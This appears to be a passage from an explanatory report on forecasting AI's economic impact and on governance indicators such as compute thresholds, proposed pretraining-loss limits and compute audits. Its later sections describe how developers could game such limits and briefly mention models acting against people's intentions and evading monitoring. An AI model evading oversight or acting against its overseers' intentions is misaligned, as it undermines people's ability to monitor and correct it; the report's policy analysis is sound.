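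These results depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, enough compute can automate every task, even physical work that would need robots. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of consumers, and firms face no delay in using AI once it can do a task. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which investors are uncertain, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. The economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. But that version also leaves out slow adoption, so it does not address the objection of economists who think adoption is the main obstacle.

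Some of GATE's omissions make its forecasts too low. It leaves out technological progress outside AI and the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without economic growth.

A rough calculation shows what happens when some tasks resist automation. GATE's default setting makes it hard to substitute one task for another, so a shortage of work on any task holds back the rest. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on the automated tasks and people move to the others. With that setting, the economy's total labour input can then rise at most to

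(1 − share of tasks automated)^(−2.54)

times its original level. This comes to 1.3 times if AI does 10% of tasks, 2.5 times at 30% and 5.8 times at 50%.

A capability index would show the same result in two cases with very different growth. If automation stopped for good at 30% of tasks, and capital kept pace with labour, the economy could grow by 20% a year for five years before the gain ran out. If AI could do the same 30%, but firms let it do only a third of those tasks and took twenty years to get that far, growth from AI would be about 1.3% a year.

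The Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that also includes the time displaced workers spend looking for new occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030 and 0.1 points to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. The researchers also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit a scenario between the two, with GDP 8% higher by 2030 and 4% fewer cognitive jobs.

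### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, to forecast the American economy. Respondents gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

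| Median forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, overall | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58% | 55% | 60% | 54% |

About 62% of adults were in the labour force in early 2026. Part of the expected fall in that share would happen without AI, because the population is ageing. Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid AI progress.

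Individual economists gave wide ranges. For growth in 2025–2029, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1.0% and 4.0% overall, and 1.2% and 5.5% in the rapid-progress scenario. In that scenario, their combined forecasts for labour-force participation in 2050 ran from 45% to 65%. At 45%, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

Even the rapid scenario's medians are far below GATE's results for much less capable AI. Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow adoption, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Some of the caution may come from the survey itself, because its forms prominently showed past growth. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it.

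Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a technological singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). At the median growth rates economists forecast, the economy would reach about that size in 2050, although the two figures may treat inflation differently.

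### Would knowing AI's capabilities settle the argument?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compares published forecasts and concludes that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, not about economics. If so, forecasts that assume the same capabilities should be much closer together.

Karger and colleagues found that assuming a particular pace of AI progress did not always narrow the spread of economists' growth forecasts. The standard deviation of the combined forecasts for growth by 2030 was 1.49 percentage points. Assuming slow or moderate AI progress reduced it by 9%, to 1.36. Assuming rapid progress increased it by 33%, to 1.98, because respondents had little idea what such capable AI would do to the economy.

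These figures combine each economist's uncertainty with the disagreement between economists. Karger and colleagues separated the two by splitting the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

| Source of variance in forecasts of growth by 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
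| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5%, so even a perfect indicator of whether AI progress would be rapid would reduce the variance of these growth forecasts by only that much on average. Such an indicator would be more useful to someone forecasting capability, or to a government that fears the extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario.

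The result probably understates how much capability matters. "Rapid" covers everything from just above the moderate scenario to systems far beyond human ability, so two economists who assumed rapid progress may have imagined very different systems. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because most written explanations described similar capabilities. Cunningham's comparison also includes people with more extreme views than the survey's respondents. Both findings could be true if economists disagree with each other mostly about effects and with AI developers mostly about capabilities.

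### Three forecasters, one set of facts

In December 2026, three forecasters want to know how much AI will have raised American productivity by the end of 2030. One tracks compute, one tracks power and one tracks institutions. They all accept the following facts:

- Sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year.
- The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 25% more electricity each year until 2030, and AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year.
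- About 12% of American workers used generative AI every day for work in November 2025, up from 9% a year earlier. Another three points would make it about 15% now.

In this example, they also agree that AI can do 40% of tasks today and saves 25% of the cost of those tasks. If adoption is measured by the share of workers who use AI daily, which is 15%, today's gain is 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.25, or 1.5%.

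The compute forecaster assumes that AI companies' research compute will keep growing as fast as chip sales, which makes it 39 times as large after four years. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models had grown at almost the same rate, so the forecaster expects horizons to become 39 times as long too. The power forecaster multiplies 1.25 by 1.4 to get 1.75-fold annual growth in the computing that the electricity can support. This forecaster therefore expects both computing and horizons to grow only about ninefold in four years.

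To convert horizons into a share of tasks, suppose that each tenfold increase in horizon lets AI do another 10% of all tasks. This rule is invented, since nobody has measured the relationship. It gives 56% of tasks for the compute forecaster and 50% for the power forecaster. Both forecasters leave adoption at 15%.

The institutional forecaster leaves capability alone and adds three points a year to daily use, which reaches 27%.

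| | Compute | Power | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons in 2030 | 39 times as long | 9 times as long | No forecast |
| Tasks AI can do | 56% | 50% | 40% |
| Adoption | 15% | 15% | 27% |
| Productivity gain | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

The choice between compute and power changes the forecast of capability more than fourfold but barely changes the forecast of productivity. The adoption assumption affects productivity much more. If the first two forecasters assumed 80% adoption because they expected firms to adopt AI wherever it works, their productivity forecasts would rise to 11.2% and 10%. The institutional forecaster's result is also sensitive to the assumed growth in daily use. If daily use kept growing at its recent rate of 32% a year instead of by three points a year, it would reach 48% by late 2030 and the productivity gain would be 4.8%.

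The compute forecaster should revise the forecast down if companies cut their spending plans. The largest cloud companies plan to raise capital spending by $500 billion from its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The macroeconomists surveyed expect continued growth but think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. On the compute forecast, time horizons double about every nine months. The forecaster could also revise it upwards if they kept doubling every seven months or faster through 2027 while chip sales grew no faster than now. Something other than compute would then be contributing more than the forecast allows.

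The power forecaster should revise the forecast up if electricity use at AI-focused data centres keeps growing by about 50% a year, as it did in 2025. The computing it supports would then increase 19-fold by the end of 2030 rather than ninefold. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect AI's share of American electricity to rise from about 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2030, or to 7.4% if AI progress is rapid. At a steady growth rate, the share would be about 2.5% or 3.8% in 2028, a large enough gap to tell the two paths apart two years early. The forecaster should revise the forecast down if local opposition stops many more projects.

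The institutional forecaster should look at daily use in late 2027. It would reach 18% if it grew by three percentage points a year and about 21% if it grew by 32% a year, so a result above 20% would favour the faster path if the survey's wording and sample stayed the same. Hours of use would be better evidence. AI assisted with about 3% of American work hours in 2024, and economists expect that share to reach 10% in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. If it passed 10% by 2028, the forecaster should raise the estimate of adoption. A law requiring a person to approve each decision an AI agent makes in fields such as lending or hiring would be a reason to lower the expected cost saving, even if daily use kept rising.

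## What happens to an indicator when people act on it?

Once a government bases a law on an indicator, or investors base their plans on it, people may change their behaviour in ways that weaken its link to what it is meant to track. By contrast, a forecaster can revise a private estimate without affecting any AI company.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described how an indicator can become unreliable when people act on it. British officials had relied on stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, but these relationships broke down when officials tried to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

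In the simplest case, people change an indicator's value without changing what it is supposed to measure, as when a developer trains a model on the answers to a benchmark. But a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, if enough people plan around it.

### Moore's law as a roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that used the trend to set targets up to 15 years ahead.

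A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials and design software, usually from different companies. No company gains much by finishing early if the others aren't ready. The roadmap set a common date for them, and each chip maker had to assume that its rivals would meet it.

Moore's law was accurate partly because companies worked to keep it accurate. Such a trend can end when companies decide that the next target costs too much, and its past smoothness doesn't help predict when that will happen. AI investment may work similarly. Investors who expect more computing to produce better models pay for data centres, which makes the forecast of more computing come true, but their belief cannot make customers want those models.

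A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a government acted on a warning of job losses and prevented them, the warning would look like a false alarm, and a later test of the indicator would record it as an error even though the indicator had worked.

### How hidden warnings change a forecast

Indicator A, which is invented, gives a warning in 80% of futures where office jobs disappear and 20% of futures where they survive. Suppose companies have a reason to hide its warnings, and they hide half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Of the 380 warnings in 1,000 futures, 190 remain, and 120 of those are correct.

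A warning that companies would have preferred to hide still raises the probability of job losses from 30% to 63%. But the absence of a warning now lowers it only to 22%, compared with 10% before, and the expected improvement in the Brier score falls from 0.067 to 0.026.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until Trump revoked it.

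Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, says compute was a reasonable proxy when legislators drafted the European law. Pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute consistently produced stronger models. Developers have since found several ways to gain capability that a FLOP count largely misses.

**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% as much compute as its pretraining took. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also used more compute per answer. A company that had pretrained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could use 10% more compute to train it for reasoning and finish at 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

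DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of that model's training compute. Regulators typically count only the compute used to train the smaller model, although much of what it learned came from the larger one.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Producing this text for phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this computing toward a model's training total, but Biden's order did not, so one model could have two official totals.

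The usual totals also leave out reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and tools such as web search that improve results after training.

Companies use these methods because they work, so none of this requires bad faith. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to reasoning. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, so they would have fallen below the American threshold even if the order had still been in force.

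Defenders of thresholds reply that a regulator only needs a way to decide which models to examine, not a precise measure of capability. Companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. The European threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

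This is a good defence against the charge that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. It is a weaker defence against the charge that thresholds miss dangerous models, and distillation and reinforcement learning make such misses more likely.

Epoch AI suggests researching better compute measures, combining them with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating particular applications or whole companies. Lowering the threshold every few years would account for more efficient pretraining, but not for new training methods whose effect per FLOP nobody understands well. Regulating whole companies would avoid deciding which operations belong to which model.

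### OpenAI's proposed limits on loss

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as one way to set the pace. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Because a lower loss is better, any limit on loss would be a minimum.

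Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would restrain progress from better algorithms and data. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that loss is the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Pachocki's article acknowledges four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that would show what action to take, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

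Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its data but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
2. A company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions.

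The third objection is the most serious, because the limit would then change AI development itself, possibly for the worse. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that labs could use the time under a limit to look for better training methods.

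### Gaming and stored-up progress

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of each correct token's probability, so a single Z with a probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

Anyone would notice that trick, but a milder version would be less obvious. Suppose the limit is 0.85 and a new model has a loss of 0.80. The developer picks a token that makes up 1% of the test text and trains the model to give it about 1/150 of its proper probability. The negative logarithm for that token rises by 5, so the average loss rises by 0.05, to the limit. The model would be nearly as useful as before, and the developer could undo the change later.

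Auditors could look for gaming by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. But it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the loss.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also worry about progress that companies discover but cannot use. If better methods kept making pretraining three times as efficient each year during an 18-month limit, a company that then dropped the limit would immediately gain a factor of about five. Someone could also leak or steal the methods. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

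They still favour a loss limit if a competent third party judges compliance. Almost any slowdown lets something accumulate, whether algorithms, chips or finished models, but they think this does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard.

Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit that leaves out reinforcement learning is incomplete but harmful only if it displaces better measures. This doesn't fully answer Kaplan's concern that companies would do more of the riskier kind of training. Larsen and colleagues also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss might gain very little time.

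### Auditing compute instead

The AI Futures Project's alternative is to limit what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it used. The company would then classify the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

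In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After a reallocation, 19% goes to capabilities and 51% to customers, and safety research and safeguards also get more. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a company's total computing grows fourfold a year, 15% of next year's total equals 60% of this year's, which is almost what the company in the example now uses for capabilities. The cap would therefore set its research computing back by about a year. That computing could still grow afterwards, and Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

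The weak point is the classification of jobs, because safety work can also improve capabilities and a company under a cap would have a reason to label doubtful jobs as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any job with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities work, but they admit there are many borderline cases. Hiding chips would be harder than relabelling jobs, because every chip-hour has to appear in the log.

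### When the best evidence is secret

Publishing an indicator can also change what it measures. When METR studied the acceleration at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions covered confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that best explains why research is speeding up may also be the most useful to rivals, and so the least likely to be made public.

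Pachocki faced a similar choice about whether to publish OpenAI's loss figures. He recognised that publishing them would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. A loss curve may be easier to publish than METR's evidence because it shows how good a model is without showing how to build it.

Secrecy can also make the public version of an indicator look more certain than the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

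Outsiders also learn about progress later than people inside the company. METR could date each model from when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, while the public sees only the release date, if the model is released at all.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was no reason to keep the report from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

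Confidential access would let more people check the evidence without giving it to competitors. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they independently reached the same conclusion, the public would need to rely less on one group's judgement. But Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's visit, and evaluators who see the same selection of evidence could all make the same mistake.

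### What makes an indicator robust?

An indicator is more robust when distorting it costs a lot and when someone independent can measure it. The ratings below are judgements.

| Indicator | How someone could distort it | Cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Choose the wording or the respondents | Very low | Someone with the questions and raw answers |
| Pretraining loss | Weaken the model on a few tokens | Low | Auditors with the model and its training code |
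| Capability index | Train on tasks that resemble the tests | Moderate | Outside testers with private questions |
| Share of computing for research | Relabel research jobs | Low without an audit | Auditors with a complete log |
| Power of a data centre | Disguise or fake large equipment | High | Anyone with satellite images and permits |

An indicator at the bottom of the table may be no more informative than the others. For example, satellite images can show that a company has a gigawatt of power but not what the company does with it. Sarma and colleagues argue that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive metric. For capability, they recommend tests from outside the AI companies, with hidden questions or new ones every month.

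Combining indicators helps only if they fail in different ways. If a company has a 50% chance of hiding a warning from each of two indicators, and the chances are independent, it has only a 25% chance of hiding it from both. If the same trick hides the warning from both, the chance is still 50%.

Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizons may be closer to the second case. Epoch AI treats the two measures' accelerations in 2024 as consistent, but *General capability* argues that the two could share a measurement artefact, because people design benchmarks with existing models in mind.

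Loss and a capability index make a better pair. Making a model worse at predicting a few tokens would raise its loss but hardly change its index score, while training it on tasks that resemble the tests would raise the score without lowering the loss much. A mismatch would give auditors a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove gaming, since reinforcement learning can also produce one legitimately. Kaplan wants to track both measures, together with models' ability to evade monitoring and AI's effect on the speed of research. But a company that measured all four itself could distort them together to mislead the public.

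Auditors could use energy data to check a company's disclosures without relying on its own figures. If the company disclosed the use of 500,000 chips but its sites had enough power and cooling for a million, they would know to ask about the remaining capacity. Some sites might still be waiting for chips, but delivery records could show whether they were.
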